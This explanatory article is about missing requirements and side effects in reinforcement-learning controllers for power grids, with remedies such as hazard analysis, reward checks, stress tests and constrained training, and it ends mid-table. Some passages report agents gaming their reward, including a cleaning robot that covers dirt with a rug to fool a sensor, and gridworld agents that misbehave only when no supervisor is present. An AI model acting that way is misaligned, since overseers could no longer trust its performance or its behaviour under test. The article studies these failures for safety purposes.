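Xiao and colleagues do not name any AI system that was running on the grid that day, or say what objective one had. They do not cite the ENTSO-E reports. Their sources for the event are an article on Portugal's health service, a general paper on blackouts, and a market commentary published a week later. They cite a 2022 article for the claim that the grid's data missed important fast dynamics, but that article predates the 2025 blackout and so cannot be evidence about it.

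They also describe the trigger as a loss of about 15 GW within five seconds, which fits poorly with the inquiry's findings. In the panel's timeline, roughly 2.5 GW disappeared over 78 seconds before Spain and Portugal began to lose synchronism. A 15 GW loss would therefore have to be part of the collapse that followed rather than its trigger.

Forecasting or monitoring software may still have performed badly. EPRI notes that the reports it examined do not document which tools the Spanish control room had or how they performed, so the claim about missing early warnings is unsupported, though not disproved. On present evidence, the blackout is not a case of learned control.

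The inquiry also rejected low inertia, a popular explanation. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* quotes the panel's finding that the system would have lost synchronism "even with significantly higher inertia values". Virtual inertia, which fixed the simulated frequency controller, would probably have made little difference here. Testing every device on the Spanish grid for low inertia alone would have missed the danger.

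### Following the rules into a blackout

The blackout is still relevant to learned controllers because it shows that equipment can meet its requirements while the grid as a whole lacks something it needs. A solar plant operating at a fixed power factor complied with the rules but did not respond to voltage. If a company had trained a learned controller to maximise energy sales under the same rules, its objective would not have rewarded responding to voltage either, and the controller would have passed any compliance test based on those rules.

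Designers may not find missing requirements in existing engineering manuals, because the manuals can omit them too. In Spain, the written rules had the same gap as the equipment. The rules dated from a time when conventional plants supplied most of the voltage control, and leaving out renewables did less damage when there were few of them. A rule that was once adequate can lack a necessary requirement after the grid changes.

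Emergency load shedding is an even starker example. It activated as designed when frequency fell, but the underlying problem was high voltage, and EPRI warns that disconnecting customers can sometimes make high voltage worse. Similarly, the operators successfully dealt with the oscillations but raised the voltage as a side effect, with no machine learning involved.

The panel's simulations indicate that larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. This supports the view that a missing capability was decisive, but it does not separate the effect of the renewable plants' fixed power factor from that of the slow reactors or the poor performance of conventional plants.

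### How much the cases establish

The cases differ greatly in how well they connect an omission to a harm.

| Case | Setting | What the objective or rules left out | Link to harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local voltage control | Simulation | Margin for phase imbalance; equipment wear | Brief violations, cause unclear; wear not reported |
| Topology agents | Simulation | N-1 security and switching limits, if the reward covers only the three constraints | Plausible, with no measured harm |
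| Highway merging | Simulation | Journey time, including that of drivers on the ramp | Demonstrated by training on the true reward |
| Commercial cooling | Live trials at two sites | No omission identified | No harm reported |
| Iberian blackout | Real grid, no evidence of learned control | Response to voltage from renewable plants | Strong, but one of several causes |

Among the learned controllers, only the highway-merging controller clearly shows that the objective caused the harm, and even that failure arguably reflects a bad measure of the task. The frequency controller is a partial case. Together they show that the mechanism is real, but they provide far too little evidence to estimate how often a learned controller on a working grid would lose a behaviour that safety depends on.

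The evidence from deployed systems is especially thin. The companies that built the controller ran the two cooling trials, which measured energy and comfort, the things the designers already had in mind. To find side effects, a live trial would also have to record what the objective leaves out, such as how often each chiller starts, before and after the learned controller takes over.

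## Finding missing requirements before deployment

To find a requirement that nobody wrote down, analysts have to start from something other than the objective. They can work backwards from the harms they want to prevent, check which outcomes earn a higher reward than others, or look for ways to make the trained controller fail in a simulator.

### Working backwards from a loss

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method associated with Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It treats safety as a control problem, so it covers component failures, the focus of many older methods, and also accidents in which every component works as designed. This makes it suitable for analysing negative side effects, because a controller that causes one is acting as its objective specifies.

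Suppose a learned controller regulates frequency using a battery that can inject or absorb 10 MW and store 10 MWh. The analysts begin by identifying losses, which are outcomes that nobody involved is willing to accept. In this example, the losses are customers losing power, damage to equipment, and injury.

The next step is to identify hazards, which are states of the system that can lead to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough. For example, the grid's frequency could leave the range in which generators stay connected, or the battery could overheat.

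The analysts then draw the control structure, a diagram of what controls what and which measurements come back. In this example, the controller sends a power setting to the inverter and receives the frequency. A separate trading program buys and sells energy from the same battery. The charge reading goes to the trading program but not to the frequency controller.

For each command in the diagram, STPA asks about four ways in which it could be unsafe.

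| Type of unsafe control action | Example for the battery |
|---|---|
| The controller does not give the command | No injection while frequency falls after a generator trips |
| The controller gives it when it does harm | Injection while frequency is already too high |
| The timing is wrong | Injection arrives so late that it reinforces an oscillation |
| It ends too soon or lasts too long | Injection stops before replacement generation has started |

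Causal scenarios explain how each unsafe action could happen. For example, injection could stop too soon because the battery is empty. The controller might have injected 1 MW all afternoon because the frequency was slightly low. A battery that started half full and loses 5% of its energy on discharge would then run out after four hours and 45 minutes. Alternatively, the trading program might have sold the energy, or the charge meter might have read too high.

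Finally, the analysts turn the scenarios into requirements. If replacement generation takes 15 minutes to start, the battery must be able to deliver 2.5 MWh, so it has to store about 2.6 MWh. It may also have to absorb 10 MW for 15 minutes after a large customer disconnects, so it should hold no more than about 7.6 MWh.

A reward that penalises only frequency deviation has no term for stored energy, and the controller may not learn indirectly to keep energy in reserve either. If each training episode lasts ten minutes, a battery that starts half full cannot run out even at full power, so training never includes the effects of an empty battery.

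The requirement should also be worded so that the battery can use its reserve in an emergency. A rule that its stored energy must never fall below 2.6 MWh would prevent this. The limit should apply only until a contingency occurs, and a separate requirement should set how soon the battery must recharge afterwards.

Analysts can read a hand-written control rule to see why it might give an unsafe command. They can't do this with a neural network, but for each unsafe action they can check whether the objective penalises it, whether the training scenarios include situations where it matters, and whether the controller receives the measurements needed to avoid it. The battery's controller fails all three checks for stored energy.

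Analysts can use STPA to find omissions before anyone has built a controller or a simulator, and it is especially good for finding gaps between two controllers that share equipment. But they still have to think of the hazards themselves. A team that listed only frequency hazards could complete every step for a Spanish battery and miss the rising voltage behind the Iberian blackout. STPA also doesn't supply numbers such as the 15 minutes, or show whether a trained controller meets the requirements.

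### Checking what the reward prefers

Designers can examine a reward before training. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) proposes eight checks and applies them to rewards from 19 publications on self-driving cars, ten of which it studies in detail.

One check is whether a reward function ranks two trajectories (complete records of a drive) the way people would. In one, the car drives successfully until it crashes halfway to its destination, and in the other it stays parked. Almost anyone would prefer the parked car, but seven of the nine reward functions for which Knox and colleagues could estimate both totals scored the crash higher. This can happen when the reward for progress over half a journey outweighs the penalty for a collision.

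The two rewards that passed did badly on a finer check, which calculates how much accident risk a reward would accept. If $G$ is the total reward for a trajectory, one solves

$$G(\text{parked}) = p\,G(\text{success}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crash})$$

for $p$, the share of successful trips at which driving is exactly as good as staying parked. Suppose that staying parked scores 0, a successful 10 km trip scores 100, and a crash halfway scores 50 for progress minus a penalty of 100. Then $p$ is one third, so the reward would accept a car that crashed on two trips out of three, or once every 10 km. To demand a million kilometres per crash, the penalty would have to be 10 million.

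Knox and colleagues estimated how often legally drunk 16- and 17-year-olds crash in the United States. A car could crash 2,000 times as often and still be acceptable under even the strictest of the nine rewards. The estimate is rough, and one of the rewards came from a racing video game, but the gap is so large that the estimate could be far off and the rewards would still allow more crashes than these drivers have. The rewards came from research papers published by 2021, so they are weak evidence about the cars on the road today.

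One objection is that a very large collision penalty may teach a car never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that designers can start from a competent policy, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves.

In another of their checks, the designer looks directly for missing attributes by listing everything that matters about the outcome and seeing what the reward leaves out. For driving, their list includes progress, time, collisions, obeying the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, passengers' experience, and effects on people outside the car. As with STPA, the check will miss anything left off the list.

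Knox and colleagues also found that designers rely heavily on trial and error. All eight teams that described their process had adjusted the reward until the learned behaviour satisfied them. These adjustments tend to remove faults that show up in test runs, but a missing reserve shows up only if a generator fails during the test. Outsiders would have struggled to catch such faults, because of the ten papers studied in detail, only one thoroughly described the reward, discounting, time step and conditions for ending a run.

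*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) finds a related gap in driving rewards that penalise only collisions, which score a drive full of near misses the same as a safer one. Similarly, a day when a power grid runs without reserve capacity and no generator happens to fail is a near miss.

The ranking check would reveal the omission in the earlier two-generator example. Even on a day without failures, a grid operator would prefer the secure schedule, but the objective ranks it lower because it costs more.

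The risk check can show whether a proposed fix is strong enough. Suppose the designer adds a charge of 10,000 for each megawatt-hour of unmet demand, and each failure of generator A leaves 50 MW unmet for an hour. A failure then costs 500,000, while running without cover saves 1,500 per hour. The objective would still favour running without cover unless A failed more than once every 333 hours (about two weeks), even though N-1 security requires cover however rarely A fails.

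These checks need only arithmetic, so teams have little reason to skip them. But they miss any harm that is the same in all the trajectories someone chose to compare. They also examine only the reward, so they can't detect relevant physics missing from the simulator or relevant situations missing from training.

### Searching for disturbances that cause harm

A stress test runs the trained controller in a simulator and searches for the disturbances that do the most harm. The tester chooses a set of disturbances $D$ and a harm score $h$, and looks for

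$$\max_{d \in D}\; h(\pi, d),$$

where $\pi$ is the controller's policy. Random testing is much weaker when failures are rare. If 1,000 randomly simulated days pass without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3% of days (at 95% confidence), which is about one day a year.

In *Understanding the Safety Requirements for Learning-based Power Systems Operations* (2021), Chen, Arnold and colleagues searched for small changes in measurements that would mislead learned controllers. The simulated attacker could alter the measurements a controller received, but not the grid itself, and had no access to the controller's internal workings. The attacker nudged each measurement up and down to see how the controller's action changed, then shifted all the measurements by up to 5% in the directions that pushed the action furthest from the original.

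The voltage regulation experiment compared two controllers trained with the standard reinforcement learning algorithms PPO and A2C against a predictive controller that planned using a simplified model of the network. The table shows average rewards over 200 test samples, where values closer to zero are better.

| Network and controller in the study of Chen and colleagues | Clean measurements | Random noise | Searched-for errors |
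|---|---|---|---|
| 6 buses, predictive | −0.67 | −0.71 | −0.73 |
| 6 buses, PPO | −0.13 | −3.11 | −5.91 |
| 6 buses, A2C | −0.31 | −0.76 | −3.06 |
| 39 buses, predictive | −1.41 | −1.55 | −2.44 |
| 39 buses, PPO | −2.91 | −1.72 | −15.44 |
| 39 buses, A2C | −1.42 | −2.22 | −8.21 |

For the A2C controller on the larger network, errors found by search made the average penalty almost six times as large, while random noise under the same size limit increased it by about half. The smaller differences mean little, because scores varied a lot between samples and PPO on the larger network did better with random noise than without it.

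In another attack on the 6-bus network, false measurements led the PPO controller to charge a battery during peak demand, which helped overload a line for more than eight of 24 hours. Chen and colleagues also attacked a controller that changes the grid's topology. The attack lowered its average reward from 202 to 42, while random noise lowered it to 169.

The voltage controllers' reward already penalised overloaded lines and voltage violations, but the learning problem did not require the controllers to tolerate measurement errors. This omission matters even if nobody attacks the grid because, as Chen and colleagues note, the altered measurements can also represent the worst case of ordinary noise.

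Their search could not have found a missing reserve, because the disturbances did not include generator failures. The choice of disturbances also matters in the one-node frequency example, where a controller with a gain of 50 is unstable below 0.25 seconds of inertia. A search over inertia values from 0.2 to 9 seconds would find the instability, but one that started at 0.5 seconds would not.

A search can also find only the failures that its simulator can reproduce. Even the wider search would miss the one-node instability if the simulator ran in continuous time, and no search can find a voltage collapse in a simulator that leaves out voltage.

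### Scores that training never sees

A stress test also needs a harm score that covers more than the training objective does. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017) describes a set of small test environments in which some agents train on a visible reward while the experimenters evaluate them on a hidden performance score.

In the side effects environment, an agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses one point per step. A box blocks the way. On the shorter route, the agent pushes the box into a position it cannot undo, while on the longer route it can still move the box back. The hidden score subtracts 5 points if the box ends up against a wall and 10 if it ends up in a corner, but the visible reward includes no penalty for where the box ends up.

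Leike and colleagues trained agents with two algorithms, A2C and Rainbow. Both learned to collect a high reward regardless of whether they could move the box back. This was expected, since neither algorithm has any mechanism for avoiding side effects. The experiment still shows that a hidden score can expose a missing requirement even when the reward is high.

An engineer could train the battery's controller on frequency alone and then count the minutes the battery spends below 2.6 MWh. If there are few, the frequency objective may already be enough to keep the battery above that level, at least in the tested conditions. If there are many, the engineer knows that the requirement has to be added separately.

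A hidden score becomes much less useful once designers start tuning the reward to improve that score. Knox and colleagues warn that trial and error can overfit a reward to the setting where designers test it. It therefore makes sense to hold back some scores and scenarios until the design is final.

Tests can also mislead if the controller can tell them apart from normal operation. In another of the gridworlds, an agent lost 30 points for taking a shortcut, but only when a supervisor was present. Both algorithms learned to take the shortcut when the supervisor was absent. A controller can learn this kind of behaviour without any intent to deceive. For example, if a grid simulator tripped generators only during the day, a controller could learn to keep the battery charged by day and let it run down at night, and still pass any daytime test.

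Hidden scores can reveal only omissions that the evaluator chose to measure. Leike and colleagues caution that a test suite can detect a problem but not rule it out.

### Explaining a trained controller

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies for Power Grid Operations*, Marzari, Leofante and Marchesini (2025) plan to apply counterfactual explanations to grid controllers. These describe how the inputs would have to change for the controller to act differently. For example, an engineer might ask how low a battery's charge must be before the controller injects less power. If no level of charge changes the amount injected, the controller ignores stored energy.

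This could uncover omissions that nobody had listed in advance, because an engineer may recognise when the controller depends on an input strangely or fails to depend on one at all. But someone still has to judge whether the controller ought to respond to that input. Marzari and colleagues present the approach as future work, so it is too early to say how well it would work on a real grid.

The existing results concern training. The experiments used a simulated power grid with six substations and rewarded the controller for keeping the grid running, avoiding overloaded or disconnected lines, and limiting costs. A separate safety cost applied when lines exceeded 95% of their capacity. The method collects situations in which the controller acted unsafely and restarts some of the training from them, less often as training goes on. Across 50 runs per method, controllers trained this way earned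 more reward and incurred lower safety costs than those trained with the standard algorithms.

Engineers could use a similar approach to feed stress-test results back into training, so that rare dangerous conditions become common in training. But the method collects only situations that the safety cost flags. Neither the reward nor the cost has a term for N-1 security, so the method would not collect a situation in which every line is below 95% but one more failure would black out a town.

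### A record of what the objective leaves out

*Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) proposes that designers document these choices in a Reward Report. The report lists the kinds of feedback and performance measures the designers considered, and explains why they chose the states, actions and rewards they did. It also includes conditions for updating the report after deployment, so that it changes with the system and its surroundings.

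They argue that the main risks in reinforcement learning come from how designers specify the task, and group those risks under four design choices. Each choice raises a useful question about the battery.

| Design choice named by Gilbert and colleagues | Question for the battery |
|---|---|
| Scoping the horizon | Are training episodes long enough for the battery to run out? |
| Defining rewards | Does anything in the reward depend on stored energy? |
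| Pruning information | Does the controller receive the charge reading? |
| Training multiple agents | What happens if many batteries respond at once? |

A useful entry might record that the frequency objective leaves out stored energy, that the trading program must keep between 2.6 and 7.6 MWh available, and that the team tested stability down to 0.5 seconds of inertia. It could require a review if measured inertia approaches that level or if anyone replaces the trading program. These review conditions matter because requirements can become incomplete when the grid changes, as happened with Spain's rules on voltage control.

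Designers can't record an omission they haven't noticed, but outsiders may find it by checking a written list of what the designers did consider. Gilbert and colleagues want third parties to be able to audit these reports and challenge them in court. For example, a grid operator reading the battery's report might notice that it omits recharging after an emergency.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk systems, which include AI intended as a safety component in running the electricity supply, road traffic and some other infrastructure. These requirements include risk management, data governance, technical documentation, record-keeping and human oversight, according to Mondaq's *Who Bears Responsibility For AI In Arbitration*.

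Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, these duties apply from 2 December 2027 for critical infrastructure. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

There has been disagreement over whether a learned grid controller is a safety component. *Being Accountable is Smart* (Volkova, Anapyanova and colleagues, 2024) objected that the original Act described safety components of infrastructure as parts the system does not need in order to function. A grid needs voltage and frequency control to function, so the rules might not have covered AI that performs them.

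The 2026 amendment defines a safety component as one intended to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or one whose failure or malfunction endangers them. This probably covers a battery that regulates frequency. Systems used only for non-safety purposes, such as optimising performance, do not count unless their failure or malfunction would endanger health and safety.

A cost-minimising scheduler is harder to classify. The European Commission published draft guidelines in May 2026, before the amendment became law. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, explains that the draft excludes systems that optimise cost or efficiency without directly protecting the infrastructure. The draft also limits the category to operators officially designated as critical entities.

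A scheduler that removes reserve has not malfunctioned in the ordinary sense, because it is following its objective. Its provider could therefore argue that it is not a safety component. A regulator could reply that it is one anyway, because an actual malfunction in the same scheduler might black out a city. If the provider's reading prevailed, the Act's high-risk duties would not apply to a type of controller that is especially likely to remove reserve.

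## Adding a known requirement as a penalty or a constraint

Once analysts know that a power grid needs backup in case a generator fails, a designer has to write that requirement into the learning problem. The designer can penalize the controller for each violation, limit total violations, or rank the goals and limit how much performance on the first can drop to improve the second. All three methods need a number $c$ that measures how badly each step violates the requirement.

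### A fixed price for each violation

A weighted penalty subtracts a multiple of the cost from the reward, so that training looks for

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \big(r_t - w\,c_t\big)\Big].$$

The weight $w$ is the price of one unit of violation. In the earlier two-generator example, each megawatt moved from the cheap generator A to the dearer generator B costs 30 per hour, and B must produce 50 MW for the grid to survive the loss of A. If B produces $b$ megawatts and each uncovered megawatt costs $w$ per hour, the hourly total is

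$$2000 + 30b + w(50-b) = 2000 + 50w + (30-w)\,b.$$

When $w$ is below 30, the total rises with $b$, so the best schedule still leaves B at zero. Above 30, the total falls with $b$, and the best schedule has full cover. A designer who raises the penalty from 5 to 25 will therefore see no improvement and might wrongly conclude that penalties don't work.

No value of $w$ reliably gives partial cover either, because at exactly 30 every schedule costs the same. Charging for the square of the shortfall does give partial cover. At 0.6 per squared megawatt, the cheapest schedule falls 25 MW short. But this charge never quite restores full cover, because leaving out the last fraction of a megawatt adds almost nothing to the cost. Even at 15 per squared megawatt, the cheapest schedule falls 1 MW short.

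The right penalty also depends on fuel prices. A penalty of 40 is enough while B costs 30 more per megawatt-hour than A. If B's fuel becomes more expensive and the gap grows to 50, a team that retrains the controller with the same penalty will lose all the cover again.

### Charging an outage at its expected cost

A designer might prefer to base the penalty on the expected harm. Suppose A fails once every 1,000 hours, and each megawatt of lost supply causes 10,000 in damage. The expected damage is then 10 per hour for each uncovered megawatt, well below 30, so the controller still drops all the cover.

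Dropping cover is cheaper on these figures because A fails less often than once every 333 hours, the break-even rate from the earlier risk check. The designer has included the harm in the objective, so the lack of cover is now a trade-off rather than a negative side effect.

Whether running without cover is a good trade-off depends on the figures. The calculation assumes that damage grows in proportion to the first 50 MW lost. If B trips under the extra load, all 100 MW are lost, and if restoring supply also takes twice as long as assumed in the price, the damage is 2 million. Running without cover saves only 1.5 million in fuel over 1,000 hours, so cover is then cheaper. Blackouts tend to spread in this way, so a price per megawatt probably understates the harm.

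If the operator must maintain N-1 security, it is an error to leave the system unable to withstand the loss of any one component, whatever an outage would cost. Penalizing the expected cost of an outage weakens that rule, because the controller can then give up this protection when failures are rare enough. Someone with the authority to relax N-1 security could decide to do so after seeing the calculation, but a designer shouldn't relax it by accident while setting a penalty.

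The timing of the penalty also matters. A penalty of 10 per uncovered megawatt every hour is equal, on average, to a penalty of 10,000 per lost megawatt when A fails. But if each training episode lasts a day, only about one episode in 42 includes a failure, and in all the others the controller gets more reward by running without cover. The hourly penalty gives the same information in every episode, so it is much easier to learn from.

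### A penalty that stopped one kind of cheating

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) tests a fixed penalty on a simulated robot that has 40 steps to clean four dirty cells on a 5×5 grid. The robot can carry dirt to a bin, one unit at a time, or cover it with a rug. The true goal is to get dirt into the bin, but the reward comes from a cheap sensor that counts the cells that don't look dirty, so covering dirt and picking it up both raise the score.

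The penalised version subtracts 2 from the reward for each covered cell, and 2 more if the episode ends while the robot is still carrying dirt. Covering a cell adds only 1, so its net reward is now negative.

| Final policy in Osei's experiment | Sensor reward alone | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor score (maximum 24) | 23 | 23 |
| Units delivered to the bin (maximum 4) | 0 | 2 |
| Cells covered | 2 | 0 |

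The two robots have identical sensor scores, so no one could tell them apart from the sensor alone. Under the first reward, the robot failed completely at the true goal. This is more a case of reward hacking than of a side effect, though the remedy would be the same for both.

The improvement was not due to the penalty alone. The penalised robot trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of each batch of its training data came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version, new experience gradually overwrote the demonstrations, and performance fell back towards that of the unpenalised robot. A penalty can discourage a controller from choosing a bad option, but the controller still has to find a good one. On a grid, recordings of how human operators handle the same situations could serve as demonstrations.

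Osei also proves that in this environment

$$\text{gain in sensor score} = \text{units delivered} + \text{cost},$$

where the cost counts covered cells and any unit that the robot still carries at the end. If a hard cap kept the cost at or below $K$ in every episode, deliveries could never fall more than $K$ below the gain in sensor score. This is a much stronger guarantee than a penalty gives, although Osei did not train a robot under such a cap. The proof works because the cost covers every way of fooling the sensor. If the robot could also push dirt under a sofa, the equation would no longer hold.

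Osei writes that the penalised robot neither hid nor abandoned dirt, but the reported totals for it are a gain of 3, two deliveries and a cost of 1. With no covered cells, that cost must be a unit of dirt that the robot picked up and never delivered. (The other robot's sensor score implies a gain of 3, while its reported gain is 2, so one of those figures is probably wrong.)

Discounting may explain why the robot leaves one unit of dirt undelivered. The robot earns 1 as soon as it picks up dirt, while the penalty of 2 comes at the end of the episode, and each step of delay reduces the penalty's weight by 5%. After 14 steps the penalty counts for less than 1, so the robot gains more than it loses by picking up dirt and keeping it, as long as it starts early enough. The same thing could happen with a battery controller if the penalty for an empty battery comes only at the end of the day.

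### A limit, with a price that adjusts itself

In a constrained Markov decision process, the designer states a limit $d$ on the expected total cost and doesn't have to guess a price. Write $J_r$ for a policy's expected total reward and $J_c$ for its expected total cost. The most common way to solve the problem is to combine them in a Lagrangian,

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big),$$

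where the multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$ plays the part of the penalty weight. Training repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy and estimate its reward and cost.
2. Adjust the policy to increase $J_r - \lambda J_c$, with $\lambda$ held fixed.
3. Replace $\lambda$ with $\max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_c - d)\big)$, where $\eta$ is a small step size.

While the cost is above the limit, step 3 raises $\lambda$, which increases the penalty for violations in the next round. When the cost is below the limit, $\lambda$ falls. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the multiplier as a learned penalty for violating the constraint.

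Suppose the two-generator problem has a limit of zero on the hourly shortfall, $\lambda$ starts at 0, and $\eta$ is 0.16. For simplicity, suppose also that step 2 always finds the best schedule. While the shortfall is 50 MW, $\lambda$ rises by 8 per round, to 8, 16, 24 and then 32. At 32 the best schedule has full cover, so the shortfall is zero and $\lambda$ stops rising. The method has found a large enough value of $\lambda$ without needing the threshold of 30 as an input.

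With a limit of 25 MW, the multiplier $\lambda$ never settles. It rises by 4 per round until it reaches 32, when the schedule switches to full cover. The shortfall is then 25 MW below the limit, so $\lambda$ drops to 28 and the cover disappears. After that, $\lambda$ alternates between 28 and 32. The average shortfall over many rounds is 25 MW, as the limit requires, but each schedule has either full cover or none. If the team stops training when $\lambda$ is 28, it deploys a controller with no cover.

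Training on realistic problems has a similar difficulty. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, point out that the usual update to the multiplier acts as integral control, which responds to accumulated error. The multiplier keeps rising until the violation stops, by which time it may be too high, and the resulting oscillation causes violations during training. They add one term that responds to the current violation and another that responds to how fast the violation is changing. In their experiments on a standard set of simulated robot tasks, these terms damped the oscillation and improved performance.

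*Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) replaces the multiplier update with a controller that estimates and compensates for disturbances, and reports less oscillation than with either earlier method. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learns a separate multiplier for each state, so that violations can be penalised more heavily in some states than in others. Using a neural network to produce these multipliers makes the oscillation worse, partly because the network can also raise the penalty in safe states close to dangerous ones. The paper proposes a correction for this.

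Constraint violations during training do little harm in a simulator but can do more on real equipment. To limit that risk, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, choose each update so that a policy that starts out safe stays approximately safe, with high probability. Their guarantee needs a lot of data. If the constraint limits the probability of harm, and the designer wants a sampling error of at most one percentage point with a 1-in-1,000 chance of missing that target at each update, the formula requires at least 166,000 trial runs per update. They successfully transferred policies from simulation to a humanoid robot and a small drone, but acknowledge that these experiments did not meet all the assumptions of the theory.

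### Grid operators' rules in a benchmark

Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues (2025) tested Lagrangian training on grid control in *RL2Grid*, a benchmark they designed with transmission system operators. Staff of operators in France, Britain and Germany are among the co-authors. The benchmark has 39 basic tasks on simulated grids with 14, 36 or 118 substations. The agent changes the network's topology in 32 of them and adjusts the output of generators and batteries in the other seven. Each episode covers a month in five-minute steps, but ends early if the grid fails to meet demand or splits into separate parts.

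The reward is a weighted sum of terms for keeping the grid running, spare capacity on the lines, and low operating costs. The benchmark also includes two operator rules similar to those Van der Sar and colleagues tried. The idle rule stops the agent from acting while every line is below 95% of its capacity, and the recovery rule uses these periods to restore the original topology one substation at a time.

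Two sets of constraints give another 64 tasks. The first assigns a cost of 1 to each step with unmet demand and 1 to each step in which part of the grid is cut off, and limits the total to zero. The second counts overloaded lines and lines that the simulator has disconnected to prevent damage, and limits the total over the episode. Marchesini and colleagues note that the first requirement applies at every instant on a real grid, but they express it as a cumulative cost because popular learning methods need that form.

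The table gives the average share of the month that the grid survived under the standard algorithm PPO. All the tasks involve topology changes at the easiest level, with 50 possible actions.

| Grid in the benchmark of Marchesini and colleagues | PPO alone | With idle rule | With recovery rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 substations | 0.74 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| 36 substations, random line failures | 0.06 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
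| 118 substations | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| 118 substations, random line failures, batteries | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.28 |

The rules helped in every case. With the idle rule, another algorithm, DQN, improved from 0.07 to 0.86 on the smallest grid. But no learner came close to running the larger grids for a month.

Marchesini and colleagues trained a Lagrangian version of PPO on the smallest grid, once with each set of constraints. It failed to control the grid effectively and often exceeded the limits. It also overloaded lines more severely than the learners with no constraint, which the researchers attribute to the difficulty of optimising performance under the constraints.

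The idle and recovery rules act directly on what the controller does, so they work from the first day of training. A constraint changes only the score, so the controller still has to learn to satisfy it. This could explain much of the difference, but the evidence against constraints comes from only one algorithm on one grid, with at most 48 hours of computing per run.

The training settings may also have hurt performance. All the learners used a discount factor of 0.9, so a consequence two hours ahead counted about 8% as much as an immediate one, in a task that lasts a month. The appendix gives the limits as 0 for overloads and 50 for unmet demand, the reverse of what the main text implies. This is probably a labelling slip, because an episode ends at the first unmet demand, so the cost for unmet demand could never get near 50.

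The smallest grid has planned maintenance but no random line failures, so a controller that satisfied both constraints there could still lack N-1 security. Marchesini and colleagues recommend that future benchmarks test each possible single failure instead of relying on random ones.

### Putting the goals in order

A priority order avoids both prices and limits on harm. The designer ranks the goals, finds the best achievable result on the first, and then improves the second as far as an allowed loss on the first permits. This loss is called the slack, $\delta$. If $V_1$ is a policy's expected reward on the first goal, $V_1^*$ is the best achievable value, and $V_2$ is the expected harm, the problem is

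$$\min_\pi V_2(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad V_1(\pi) \ge V_1^* - \delta.$$

*A Multi-Objective Approach to Mitigate Negative Side Effects* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2020) uses this order, with the assigned task first and side effects second. In the two-generator example, the task is to keep costs down. A slack of 750 per hour lets B produce 25 MW, which halves the shortfall, and a slack of 1,500 lets B cover all of it. Unlike a simple penalty, this method can reliably produce the halfway schedule.

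*Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022), a longer version of the work, explains how to calculate the smallest slack that avoids a known side effect altogether. The agent solves the task once as usual, then again with every harmful action forbidden. The difference between the two results is the slack it needs. For the generators, the results are 2,000 and 3,500, so the slack is 1,500. If the second problem has no solution, the side effect is unavoidable, and a person has to choose the slack.

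Their planner applies the slack at each step by discarding any action whose long-run value is more than $(1-\gamma)\delta$ below that of the best action, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With $\gamma = 0.95$ and a slack of $\delta = 10$, each action may lose at most 0.5, and the losses can't add up to more than 10 over the discounted future. However, this also rules out a single loss of 1, which would use only a tenth of the slack.

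Saisubramanian and colleagues tested the method on two simulated tasks. In one, an agent pushes a box across a floor where some surfaces are easily dirtied. In the other, a version of their puddle example, the car can drive quickly at a cost of 1 per move or slowly at a cost of 2, and a splash carries a penalty of 10 if pedestrians are nearby and 5 if not. Where the side effects were avoidable, the slack needed was typically within 15% of the cost of the task. Allowing more of that slack tended to reduce the harm with little effect on the cost.

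They also point out as a weakness that the method uses all the slack it has, even for a tiny reduction in harm. If the first half of the slack removes nearly all the damage, the method will still use the other half to reduce what remains.

The task-first order suits harms that are not safety-critical, but a grid operator would usually want safety first. In the two-generator example, the operator would find the schedules with no shortfall and then choose the cheapest, which assigns 50 MW to each generator. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, developed learning algorithms for objectives with a strict priority order, proved that the algorithms converge to policies that respect the order, and used them to impose safety constraints.

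But a strict order can also make lower-ranked goals irrelevant. If the first goal is to keep voltage as close as possible to nominal, some small improvement is nearly always available, so cost may never influence the decision. A designer can avoid this by setting a threshold beyond which further improvement doesn't count, but learning with such thresholds is difficult. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024) notes that earlier methods were heuristics without theoretical guarantees, and that some failed to reach the goal at all. It offers practical fixes and a different algorithm that may overcome these problems.

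### Limits that rule out rare disasters

A limit on average harm can permit rare disasters. If the limit is 1 unit of harm per day, a controller may cause 1 unit every day, 30 units once every 30 days, or 300 units once every 300 days. All three controllers meet the limit, even if 1 unit is a minor voltage excursion and 300 units is a regional blackout.

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares several stricter kinds of limit. The table shows the main options, including one from other work that limits the worst cases. $C$ is the total cost over a day or an episode.

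| Type of limit | Condition |
|---|---|
| Average cost | $\mathbb{E}[C] \le d$ |
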